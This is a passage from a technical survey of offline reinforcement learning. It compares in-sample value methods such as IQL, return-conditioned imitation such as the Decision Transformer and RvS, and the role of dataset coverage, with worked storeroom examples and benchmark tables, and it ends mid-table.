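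MSG later did better than IQL on the medium and large mazes, but IQL's critic is still a common component, probably because it trains quickly and works with almost any policy. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) combines it with a one-step flow policy. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses it to estimate rewards-to-come in a method that must also respect safety limits. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) trains it alongside CQL for contrast.

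### Other routes to the in-sample maximum

*Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) keeps the overall scheme but replaces the expectile loss with an exponential one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{(Q-V)/\eta} - (Q-V)/\eta - 1\big]$$

The loss is smallest when $V = \eta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{Q/\eta}]$, a soft version of the maximum that *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) also writes out. For four equally likely Q-values of 0, 0, 0 and 1, this gives 0.36 at $\eta = 1$ and 0.86 at $\eta = 0.1$. The exponential makes the loss very sensitive to outliers, since a Q-value $10\eta$ above $V$ adds about 22,000 to it. Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) found in *IDQL* that this kind of loss could be unstable in practice.

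*The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses a soft maximum, but sums over the actions the behaviour policy might take without weighting them by how often it takes them. A rare good action therefore counts as much as a common one with the same value. As the temperature falls, the result approaches the in-sample maximum.

Sparse Q-learning (Xu et al., 2023) derives its value loss from an explicit penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. Its policy gives sufficiently bad actions a weight of exactly zero, whereas AWR always gives them some weight. According to *AlignIQL* (2024), the derivation of Sparse Q-learning helps explain why a large $\tau$ can hurt IQL.

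### Where unseen actions come back

Even when in-sample targets keep unseen actions out of the values, the policy can still choose them. In the earlier pillar example, a Gaussian policy trained with AWR heads straight for the pillar at any value of $\beta$, because steering left and steering right get equal weights. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that a Gaussian policy also failed at every temperature they tried in a small problem with three clusters of actions. They instead draw several actions from a diffusion model trained to imitate the data and take the one with the highest Q-value.

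They also worked out which policy IQL's values describe. It weights each recorded action's original probability by $\tau$ if the action's value is above $V$ and by $1-\tau$ if below. At the shelves with $\tau = 0.9$, that policy lifts the parcel half the time. The deployed policy, which AWR extracts with $\beta = 1$, lifts it 86% of the time, so the critic's values are accurate for a different policy from the one deployed.

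Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, point out that AWR's actions stay within the region spanned by the recorded ones. This rules out the full-power actions that untreated critics rate highly, but not actions that hit the pillar. They still advise against AWR because it makes poor use of the learned values, and recommend following the critic's gradient with a cloning penalty. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) presents both methods. But the gradient depends on the critic's estimates around the action the policy proposes, so policy extraction again relies on values that have not been corrected against recorded actions.

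In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) kept IQL's value learning fixed and changed only the policy extraction. On expert data from Hopper and HalfCheetah, AWR kept its high returns. When they trained a chain of further policies, each allowed to differ slightly from the one before, the later policies collapsed at the same setting. Gradient-based extraction failed there even with a single policy. But on Hopper data from an agent's learning history, longer chains improved on AWR. Under these settings, the two kinds of extraction can't move equally far, so the results don't rank them fairly, but they show that in-sample values can lead to either a good policy or a useless one.

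The values also depend on generalization. When a state has only one recorded action, $V$ can estimate the value of the best action there only by generalizing from similar states. If two sets of shelves look alike but one is full, runs that lifted parcels onto the empty shelves will raise the estimated value of standing at the full ones. This amounts to assuming that lifting a parcel onto the full shelves would work, even though no target was computed from that unseen action.

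The analysis in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that an update at a recorded action also moves the values of very close actions roughly towards their own targets, with an error that grows with distance. The paper's method therefore mixes two maxima in its target, giving weight $\lambda$ to a maximum over actions within a distance $\epsilon$ of the data and $1-\lambda$ to the in-sample maximum. If the critic's slope is at most $K$, this raises values above the in-sample ones by no more than

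$$\frac{\lambda\,\epsilon\,K\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $K = 1$, the limit is 9.9 if the target uses only nearby actions and about 2.5 if $\lambda = 0.25$. A critic ten times as steep would raise both limits tenfold.

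## Imitating the better behaviour in the data

In-sample learning controls which actions enter the Bellman target, while imitation methods drop the target and use supervised learning on recorded actions. These labels never change, so errors can't feed back into later training. If a dataset contains some good behaviour, a learner might only need to find and copy it.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) make the best-known case for this view. They conjecture that value-based methods need constraints or pessimism because optimizing a policy against a learned function exploits the function's errors, and that a method without this step needs neither. They add that Bellman updates pass rewards back slowly and that discounting can make an agent short-sighted. In their Key-to-Door test, an agent walks through three rooms and earns a reward at the door in the last one only if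 it picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, a policy that cloned only the successful ones reached the reward 95% of the time, while CQL reached it 13% of the time.

The tandem experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues support part of this argument. The copy failed even without bootstrapping because it still chose the action with the highest estimated value, which a policy trained by imitation does not do.

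### Cloning the best trajectories

*Filtered behaviour cloning* clones only the top fraction of trajectories, ranked by return. Without discounting, the three storeroom runs have returns of 2 (drop the parcel at the door), 1 (carry it in and leave it on the floor) and 5 (start at the shelves and lift it). Cloning the best two gives a policy that drops parcels at the door and lifts them at the shelves. Cloning only the best one leaves no example of what to do at the door, because that run started at the shelves.

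Choosing the fraction therefore means trading data quality against quantity. Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off on eight D4RL-style datasets, including one from a Hopper agent's learning history, and on the Atari game Pong with 1% of an online agent's data. A Pong score of 100 matches a professional player's.

| Data cloned | Hopper, learning history | Average of eight datasets | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
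| Top 10% | 70.6 | 56.7 | 2.5 |
| Top 25% | 58.6 | 52.7 | 13.3 |
| Top 40% | 31.0 | 49.4 | 72.7 |
| All | 27.6 | 39.5 | 85.2 |

Strict filtering improved performance when data were plentiful but ruined it when they were scarce. It also does harm when there is little bad behaviour to remove. On a small set of kitchen demonstrations that all complete the task, cloning everything scored 65.0 and cloning the top 10% scored 4.0. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the best fraction to keep requires testing policies in the environment, so they treat filtered cloning as a diagnostic tool rather than a realistic method.

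### The Decision Transformer

A *return-conditioned policy* learns from every trajectory, good or bad, by treating each one as an example of how to get the return that it got. In the Decision Transformer, a trajectory becomes the sequence

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots \qquad \text{where} \qquad \hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

The *return-to-go* $\hat R_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end. A run with rewards of 1, 0 and 3 has returns-to-go of 4, 3 and 3.

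A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, takes the most recent steps of this sequence as input. Each step has a return-to-go, a state and an action, so the 30 steps used for most of the Atari games make 90 inputs. The network predicts each recorded action using only the state at that step and the inputs before it, and training reduces the error of these predictions.

At deployment there is no recorded return, so the user supplies one. If the user requests a return of 4 and the first action earns 1, the next return-to-go is 3, and so on until the episode ends. Chen and colleagues found that the returns obtained correlated highly with the returns requested on every task they tried. On the datasets in the table, the Decision Transformer scored 82.7 on Hopper, 56.1 on average and 106.1 on Pong. With plentiful data it did about as well as the best filtered cloning, and it did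 better on Pong, presumably because it could also learn from the lower-scoring games.

Performance on Atari depended heavily on the history. When the network received only the current step, its Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the network identify which of the many policies in the data produced the actions.

### What the transformer contributes

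Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, replaced the transformer with an ordinary network of two hidden layers that sees only the current state and the desired outcome. The outcome was either a return (averaged over the remaining time) or a goal, such as a location in a maze. These are average D4RL scores:

| Method | Running tasks | Ant mazes | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 39.6 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
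| Filtered cloning | 56.2 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.0 | 19.8 | – |
| RvS, given a return | 54.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| RvS, given a goal | – | 53.5 | 54.0 |

On these tasks, the transformer adds little. Emmons and colleagues attribute their results to careful choices of network size and regularization. Their network's layers have 1,024 units, more than in most reinforcement learning networks, because a single network has to represent good, mediocre and bad behaviour. The comparison doesn't include Atari, where Chen and colleagues found history important.

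The choice of outcome to condition on mattered far more than the architecture. A run that fails to reach the maze's goal has a return of 0, but it still shows how to reach every place it passed through. Goal-conditioning uses this information, but it requires knowing that the reward depends on reaching a particular place, which a dataset of rewards doesn't directly provide.

Emmons and colleagues also examined a Walker2d dataset that mixes runs from a half-trained agent with runs from an expert. Requesting a score of 100 produced about 70, and requesting 110 produced about 105. The policy could imitate either group but nothing in between, so it was in effect filtering the data. The method beat plain cloning only slightly on data from random policies, which contain little worth imitating. Emmons and colleagues tuned the requested return separately for each task and describe choosing it without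 access to the environment as an open problem.

### When a high return was luck

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 4, and another gives 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Their average rewards are 4 and 1. In every run with a return of 10, the agent took the second action, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 always chooses that action.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what such a policy learns from unlimited data. By Bayes' rule, for a requested return $g$,

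$$\pi(a|s,g) = \pi_\beta(a|s)\,\frac{P(g|s,a)}{P(g|s)}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and the probabilities describe the returns that followed in the data. If the behaviour policy gambled only 1% of the time, the gamble's probability would be 0.01 × 0.1 / 0.001 = 1, the same as if it had gambled often. The formula is still in use: *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to several returns at once, so that a user can request a level for each of several objectives.

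Requesting 4 would fix this example, but sometimes no request works. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and the behaviour policy takes it 10% of the time, while the other succeeds 10% of the time and the behaviour policy takes it 90% of the time. Half of the recorded successes then come from each action. However much data it is trained on, a policy conditioned on success will therefore choose each action about half the time and succeed about 50% of the time, although always choosing the first action would succeed 90% of the time.

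IQL avoids the same mistake by averaging over random outcomes before it favours high values. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) do something similar for return-conditioning in *You Can't Count on Luck*, proving that a policy can reliably achieve the outcome it is conditioned on only if that outcome carries no information about the environment's randomness. In the first example, the probability that the gamble succeeded rises from 10% to 100% once we know that the run earned 10, so a return of 10 does not meet this condition.

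Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into clusters and replaces each trajectory's return with its cluster's average. One network assigns the clusters and another predicts the next state. Training rewards the first network when its clusters help predict the agent's actions, and penalizes it when they help predict the next state. The clusters should reflect what the agent did and not how lucky it was. In the example, every gamble is assigned a return of 1, including those that originally returned 10, and every safe choice is assigned a return of 4. Requesting a return of 4, now the highest in the data, selects the safe action.

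Paster and colleagues built three tasks with random outcomes, because the usual benchmarks have almost no randomness. In one, a Connect Four opponent fails to block the rightmost column 20% of the time, and part of the data comes from a policy that always plays that column. The best possible average score is 1 on each task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
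| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2048, simplified | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives the Decision Transformer's Connect Four score as no more than 0.2, which would make the difference larger. On 2048, using all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not help the Decision Transformer. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment. Its two networks train against each other, which can be unstable, and different runs can produce different clusters. It also reintroduces a kind of value estimate, since a cluster's average return estimates how good that behaviour is, though it involves no bootstrapping.

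### When no trajectory shows the whole route

Suppose one recorded trajectory goes from A to B and then fails, and another goes from C to B and then reaches the goal. An agent that starts at A should go to B and continue to the goal. Value learning finds this route easily by stitching the two trajectories together.

The data contain no example of success from A, so a return-conditioned policy is undefined when success is requested there. Requesting failure at A gives a well-defined policy that may well go to B, but the return-to-go is still 0 on arrival, so the policy then imitates the trajectories that fail from B. Changing the request to success at B would work for a policy whose only inputs are the current state and the requested return. It might not help a Decision Transformer, whose input also includes the earlier visit to A, because no trajectory in the data passes through A and succeeds.

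Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether neural networks would bridge this gap by generalizing. In a simulated navigation task, some runs went up from the starting area without reaching the goal, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS did almost as well as value learning, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added runs that went right from the starting area, away from where the first two sets of runs met, RvS failed too. It had succeeded earlier by copying the only behaviour recorded near the start, which happened to lead to that meeting point.

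### Conditions for success

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return-conditioning works under three conditions:

- *Return coverage.* From every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$.
- *Near-determinism.* At each step, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- *Consistency.* The request falls by exactly the reward received, as in the Decision Transformer.

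With unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1 over $H$ steps, the policy's average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

For $H = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing. The bound is looser because luck can more easily explain a return that is rarer in the data. In a fully deterministic environment, the shortfall is zero, and the policy is optimal if the user requests the best achievable return and the data contain it.

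Meeting that last requirement can take a very large amount of data. In one deterministic example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the better first action leads to a state where the behaviour policy rarely collects the larger reward, so high returns are even rarer after that action than after the worse one. Requesting a return of 3 selects the worse action about 94% of the time, and only requests above $H/2$ reliably select the better one. Seeing such a return takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ trajectories, or ten billion for $H = 20$, whereas value learning needs only examples of the individual transitions.

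They built a milder version of this problem by surrounding a goal with a ring of negative rewards. A random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so almost no recorded run had a positive return. The return-conditioned policies never learned to get a positive return.

If the requested return is higher than any in the data, $\alpha$ is zero and the guarantee disappears. Bayes' formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates. This resembles the original problem with unseen actions, except that the unfamiliar input is now the return. Sometimes the extrapolation helps. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues exceeded the best recorded return by requesting a higher one. The results were worse in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, where Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained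 RvS on HalfCheetah data from a half-trained agent, for which plain cloning scores about 43. They requested returns 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from random to expert performance, all probably above anything in the data. As the requested return rose, the score fell from 43.1 to 36.8 to 25.5.

### Repairs, with and without a value function

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the consistency condition. Their method, R²CSL, trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy and a second model that estimates the highest return recorded from each state. At every step, the policy conditions on that estimate instead of on what remains of the original request. An agent that has come from A now requests success at B and achieves it. Chen and colleagues had done much the same in a small demonstration, finding shortest paths from random walks by requesting the largest possible return at each point.

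But this only partly restores stitching. At A, every recorded return is still zero, so the policy does not learn to prefer B. In the storeroom, the highest return recorded from the door is 2, so the policy drops the parcel there, although carrying it in and lifting it would earn 5. Liu and colleagues prove that an extended version, which uses the best returns over several steps, can find the best policy within the data. Their maze test resembles the easier of the two navigation tasks above, because the recorded runs from the difficult starting point all head towards the junction.

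The second model can use an expectile, as IQL does, or a quantile. For returns of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the 0.9-expectile is 0.75, so the policy would be asked for a return that no run achieved. The 0.9-quantile is 1, which one run did achieve. Neither method corrects for lucky outcomes. Given a choice between a guaranteed return of 4 and a possible return of 10, R²CSL chooses the risky option because the highest recorded return is 10.

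The table gives averages over nine running datasets and uses the quantile version of R²CSL. The second row takes the best of the three requests for each dataset.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| RvS, best single request | 58.2 |
| RvS, best request per dataset | 65.2 |
| R²CSL | 66.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| R²CSL with a transformer | 76.4 |
| R²CSL with a transformer and a Q-function | about 85 |
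| QT | 89.8 |

Most of R²CSL's advantage over RvS disappears when RvS gets a suitable request for each dataset. RvS averaged 71.7 on the same tasks when Emmons and colleagues tuned its requests, though their training set-up differed. R²CSL is still useful because it chooses its requests without any test runs.

With a transformer, R²CSL scores less than two points above the plain Decision Transformer, and restoring a Q-function adds about 8.5 more. Two earlier methods also use learned values. QT uses them both to train the policy and to choose the return to request, while QDT replaces the recorded returns with values from a Q-function before training the transformer. Some recent robot policies condition on an estimated advantage, which also requires a value function. Two of the alternatives Liu and colleagues review need no Q-function. The Elastic Decision Transformer shortens the history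 when earlier steps are unhelpful, and Reinformer estimates the highest return with an expectile.

Without a Q-function, R²CSL scored at most 0.5 in the medium ant mazes, where stitching matters most. Cloning the successful runs scored 42.1 and 37.2 in those mazes in Emmons and colleagues' experiments.

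## Collecting broader data

The remedies described so far take the dataset as given. The remaining remedy is to collect data that include the missing actions. If a single recorded run had included throwing the parcel and the resulting reward of −10, ordinary Q-learning would have corrected its estimate of 8 without any constraint, penalty or special target. Yarats and colleagues argue that collecting data matters as much as improving algorithms, and that sufficiently varied data can remove the need to correct for extrapolation error.

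### Ordinary learners on large Atari logs

In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) trained five agents on each of 60 Atari games using a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard deep version of Q-learning, and recorded everything the agents experienced while learning. Each agent's log has 50 million transitions, from its first random moves to its most skilled play. The researchers then trained new agents on the logs alone, without constraining the policy or penalizing unseen actions.

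In the table, a score of 100 matches the fully trained online DQN agent, and 0 matches random play. QR-DQN predicts the distribution of returns, not just their average. REM, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, trains 200 value estimates together. In each batch, it takes a new random weighted average of the estimates and applies the Bellman target to that average.

| Offline learner | Median score | Games won against online DQN, out of 60 |
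|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimizer | 83.4 | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimizer | 111.9 | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9 | 45 |
| REM | 123.8 | 49 |

Changing the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the network's weights, improved DQN's score more than twice as much as switching from DQN to REM afterwards. Behaviour cloning did poorly because the logs mix good play with a lot of bad play.

This result is compatible with the failures on Hopper because the data were very different. A complete training log includes many actions that the agent overvalued, tried and found to be bad, while expert data have no such corrections. Agarwal and colleagues note that standard algorithms also failed on Atari when the data came from a single, partly trained DQN agent.

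The final-buffer experiment, in which DDPG failed on the complete log of another DDPG agent, is harder to explain. In a similar experiment by Agarwal and colleagues on three simulated robots, TD3, a later algorithm, did about as well as BCQ and much better than both offline DDPG and the agent that had collected the data. So the earlier failure was partly due to DDPG itself. But TD3 is already slightly pessimistic, because it uses the lower of two critics' estimates in its targets.

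The size of the dataset also matters. When trained on a random 10% of the trajectories from five games, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched online DQN, but they did drastically worse with 1%. The smaller sample came from the same mixture of policies but covered it with only about 500,000 transitions. CQL's strong result on Q\*bert came from this 1% setting, so pessimism can still be valuable when a varied dataset is small.

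The offline agents also got worse if they trained for too long, so Agarwal and colleagues used test games to decide when to stop.

### Exploring first and choosing the task later

In ExORL, Yarats and colleagues collected data without any task in mind:

1. *Collect.* An agent explores for a million steps without a task reward. They tried nine ways of exploring. One takes random actions, three seek out transitions that a learned model predicts badly, two try to visit as wide a range of states as possible, and three learn a varied set of skills.
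2. *Relabel.* For each recorded step, a program calculates the reward that a chosen task would have given.
3. *Learn.* An offline algorithm trains on the relabelled data.

The same recordings of a robot wandering around a storeroom could therefore train one robot to put parcels on shelves and another to leave them at the door.

Yarats and colleagues compared five algorithms: behaviour cloning, TD3+BC, CQL, critic-regularized regression (which imitates the actions that a critic favours) and plain TD3. TD3 usually did best, although it was the only value-based method of the five with no mechanism for offline use. On a simulated two-legged walker, algorithms nearly solved standing and walking from a single dataset, and made reasonable progress on running.

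TD3+BC differs from TD3 mainly in its cloning penalty. It performed poorly because the penalty made it imitate an explorer's actions, which have nothing to do with the task. With the penalty set to zero, it would have done about as well as TD3. The right strength for a constraint therefore depends on the data, and on these datasets it was close to zero.

In the paper, TD3 did 106% better on average with exploratory data than with the training log of an agent that had learned to stand. However, this average covers standing, walking, running and flipping, and the agent had only tried to stand. When the training and test tasks were the same, ordinary logs worked well, and TD3+BC performed best on them. The main benefit of exploration was that one dataset could serve several tasks.

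A modest amount of exploratory data provided much of this benefit. Yarats and colleagues mixed exploratory trajectories into task-specific data, keeping the total at a million transitions. With 25% exploratory data, TD3 did almost as well on new tasks as with 100%. A relatively small share of exploratory data also let TD3 match TD3+BC on the original task.

Exploring more widely didn't always help. On a reaching task with a robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight other methods, which spent too much time moving the arm outside its workspace. On a running task with the simulated cheetah, no dataset led to near-optimal performance, probably because the exploration methods rarely got the cheetah running fast.

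### Measuring coverage and quality

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines two measures that separate how varied a dataset is from how well its policies behaved. Let $u(D)$ be the number of distinct state-action pairs in dataset $D$, and $\bar g(D)$ the average return of its trajectories. Then

$$\text{SACo}(D) = \frac{u(D)}{u(D_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \text{TQ}(D) = \frac{\bar g(D)-\bar g(D_{\text{random}})}{\bar g(D_{\text{expert}})-\bar g(D_{\text{random}})}$$

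State-action coverage (SACo) compares the dataset's coverage with that of a reference dataset of the same size, usually an online agent's training log. Trajectory quality (TQ) is 0 for random behaviour and 1 for expert behaviour.

In the storeroom, there are five possible state-action pairs: dropping the parcel or carrying it in at the door, and leaving, lifting or throwing it at the shelves. Suppose the reference dataset contains all five. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an expert that always starts at the door earns 4.5, and a robot that chooses at random earns 0.4 on average. Here are three datasets of ten steps each:

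| Recorded runs | Distinct pairs | SACo | Average return | TQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drop the parcel at the door | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Five carry it in and lift it | 2 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Two drop it, two leave it on the floor, one lifts it, one throws it | 5 | 1 | 0.22 | −0.04 |

A policy cloned from the second dataset would be perfect, while a Q-learner trained on the same data might overvalue throwing. The third dataset contains all the information a Q-learner needs, even though imitating it would produce a terrible policy.

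The same pattern appeared in a large experiment in which researchers trained nine algorithms on each of 150 datasets from six small deterministic environments, 6,750 runs in total. DQN and its relatives needed high state-action coverage (SACo) to do well, and behaviour cloning needed high trajectory quality (TQ). BCQ, CQL and critic-regularized regression did well if either measure was high or both were moderate. Complete training logs balanced the two well, which helps explain why so many algorithms do well on them. The researchers scored each run by its best policy, which they found by testing in the environment. This probably overstates how well unstable methods perform.

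SACo treats all pairs as equally important, so the second dataset scores only 0.4 even though it fully covers the best policy. It also breaks down when states are continuous, because almost every recorded pair is then distinct and every dataset scores about 1.

It also ignores how often each pair appears. Xi, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning*, derive a bound on extrapolation error in which each action contributes in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it appears in that state. Suppose the data contain 100 visits to a state with two actions:

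| Split of the data | Policy that picks either action equally | Policy that always picks the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.211 | 0.105 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that random behaviour gives the best data for unconstrained learners, but they assume that the learned policy is equally likely to take any action. For a policy that prefers the common action, the uneven data are better. (They also propose a "randomness" score that they describe as highest for random behaviour. By their own formula, it is lowest.)

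Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, propose a more recent measure, meant to predict how well offline algorithms will do before anyone trains them. It compares recorded actions with random ones, using the distance between the two actions and the random action's value under a critic trained for the behaviour policy. On D4RL's running tasks, it correlated more strongly with the average score of several offline algorithms than the average reward or average Q-value did.

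But the measure requires the critic's values for random actions, which extrapolation error corrupts. The test also used datasets that differ mainly in the skill of the policy that collected them, so it shows that the measure can predict quality. The measure might well underrate exploratory data like ExORL's, which has good coverage but records poor behaviour.

### One network for forty games

If broad data help with a single task, they might also let one network learn many tasks. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) tests this by training a single network on 40 of the Atari games, using Agarwal and colleagues' logs. Its method, scaled Q-learning, builds on CQL. The comparison is with a Decision Transformer that has more than twice as many parameters. Scores are percentages of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games:

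| Training data | Score of the data | Scaled Q-learning | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% of each log (400 million transitions) | 51 | 77.8 | 30.6 |
| Complete logs (2 billion transitions) | 93.5 | 114.1 | 111.8 |

With complete logs, scaled Q-learning and the Decision Transformer performed almost equally well. With only the early, less skilled play, scaled Q-learning did much better than the play in the data, while the Decision Transformer did worse. The early data contained little good play to imitate, but value learning could combine the useful parts of many mediocre games. Each main result comes from a single training run because the networks took so much compute to train, but a gap of 47 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

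Varied data weren't enough on their own. In an earlier attempt to use CQL on these games, larger networks hadn't helped. Scaled Q-learning needed a different image-processing network, rescaled internal features, and a loss for predicting a distribution of returns instead of a single value. It did much worse with the usual squared error, possibly because returns have different ranges in different games. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports a similar problem in online RL, where larger networks trained on 63 variants of Asteroids did much worse than smaller ones with squared error but slightly better with a classification loss. Scaled Q-learning also kept CQL's penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether 400 million varied transitions would have made pessimism unnecessary.

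The title's claim that Q-learning "generalizes" refers partly to outperforming the data and partly to performance on new games. The network needed further training on the new games, after which its learned features led to more than 80% better performance than those of rival methods. Neither result shows that a policy can handle situations absent from its data.

### New levels and new instructions

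Mediratta, You and colleagues tested this directly in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their main benchmark was Procgen, a set of 16 video games that can generate an unlimited number of levels. For each game, they collected a million transitions from 200 levels, used 50 more levels to choose settings, and tested the resulting policies on 100 others.

When the data came from expert agents, behaviour cloning beat BCQ, CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer on both the training levels and the new ones. This is no surprise with expert data, but cloning also won on an equal mix of data from the expert and from an agent half as good.

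The mixed data were fairly good, averaging about three quarters of the expert's return. But their quality can't fully explain cloning's advantage, because when Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with the same kind of mixture, the offline reinforcement learning methods matched or beat cloning on most games. With the multi-level mixture, every method's performance fell by a similar amount between the training levels and new ones. Cloning's advantage therefore came mainly from learning the 200 training levels better, and much less from generalizing better.

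All the offline methods did worse than PPO, the online algorithm that produced the expert data. However, PPO had trained for 25 million steps per game, which is much more experience than a million recorded transitions provide.

They also varied the amount and the variety of the expert data separately:

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 100,000 training levels | 1 million transitions | Large improvement |
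| 1 million to 10 million transitions | 200 training levels | Slight improvement |

A million transitions provide 5,000 steps per level across 200 levels, but only about ten per level across 100,000. Spreading the transitions over many levels was far more useful than concentrating them in a few. This fits the earlier HalfCheetah result, in which more expert data didn't help.

The second benchmark, WebShop, is a simulated shopping site where an agent must find and buy a product that matches a written description. Mediratta and colleagues used cloning, BCQ and CQL to train policies on human demonstrations for 398 descriptions, chose settings using 54 more, and tested the policies on 500 new ones. Cloning had the highest average score and the highest rate of complete success on the new descriptions, although BCQ had a slightly higher success rate on the training descriptions. Longer training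 improved all three methods' performance on the training descriptions but worsened it on new ones.

Cloning may not keep its lead on Procgen. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes a method that learns a model of each game from offline data, then trains a policy inside the model on the situations that seem most informative. It reports better results than leading offline algorithms on new levels of all seven Procgen games tested. Making better use of the same data can therefore also improve generalization. Park and colleagues found earlier that lower-quality data with high coverage could help a policy cope with unfamiliar states at test time.

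The difference between size and variety also appears within a single task. In *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) found that policies cloned from a random 1–5% of the data for D4RL's running tasks performed about 90% as well as policies cloned from all of it. Image classifiers need about 20% of their data to reach the same relative performance. Choosing examples with high estimated values from rarely visited states worked better than choosing at random.

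Except in the expert datasets, Lei and colleagues had first replaced the recorded actions with those of a near-expert policy, which they obtained by running an offline algorithm on the original data. The small samples were enough to copy a good policy but might not have been enough to discover one, so this doesn't mean that offline reinforcement learning could discard 95% of its data.

### When nobody can explore

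ExORL's experiments used simulators. Someone with an accurate simulator can usually train an agent online, which removes the main reason for learning offline. Collecting exploratory data is still worthwhile if many later tasks can reuse it, or if exploring on a real machine is practical. For example, a laboratory could let a robot arm move around for a week behind a safety screen.

In other settings, actions are missing from the data because trying them could cause harm. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives examples of what exploration could cause, including accidents with self-driving cars, crashes of production machines and large trading losses. In medicine, a doctor would have to give some patients treatments to learn their effects, rather than because they seemed best. A carefully designed trial can compare a few reasonable treatments, but it can't ethically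 cover every dose in every condition.

Collecting more ordinary records doesn't solve this problem because they don't add the variety that's needed. If doctors never give a certain drug to patients with kidney failure, ten million more records won't show what would happen if they did.

Someone with a fixed dataset also can't collect broader data. Measures of coverage might help them choose between behavior cloning, a constrained method and ordinary Q-learning. But if a potentially good action is absent from the data, the algorithm still has to avoid it or extrapolate its value.

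## When value learning beats filtered imitation

A learner can estimate values from a whole dataset or clone only the best part of it. Expert data seem to favour cloning, because there is nothing to filter out. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) asked whether value learning could outperform cloning even on such data.

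### How imitation error grows with the horizon

Their analysis assumes that a trajectory can earn at most 1 in total, as when a robot either completes its task or fails. Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon, $S$ the number of states and $N$ the number of recorded transitions. $C^*$ measures how well the data match the best policy. For each state-action pair, divide how often the best policy visits it by how often it appears in the data. $C^*$ is the largest of these ratios, and it equals 1 if the best policy collected the data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall from the best possible return is at most

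$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{value learning: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}} + \frac{C^*SH}{N}$$

The clone copies the proportions of actions in the data and acts at random in states missing from the data. The term $SH/N$ is the return lost because of those missing states. The chance of meeting one is roughly $S/N$ at each step, which adds up to $SH/N$ over $H$ steps, and a robot that meets one loses at most the whole return of 1. (Without that cap, the loss could grow with $H^2$, as in the earlier bound on cloning errors.) The other term is the return lost by copying the demonstrator's mistakes. It doesn't contain $N$, so more data of the same kind can't reduce it.

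The value learner is a lookup-table method that subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty shrinks as examples accumulate. Its whole bound falls as $N$ grows. An expert that errs on 1% of its steps, without changing which states it visits, gives a $C^*$ of about 1.01. With 20 states and a horizon of 100, the bounds are:

| Expert | Transitions | Cloning | Value learning |
|---|---|---|---|
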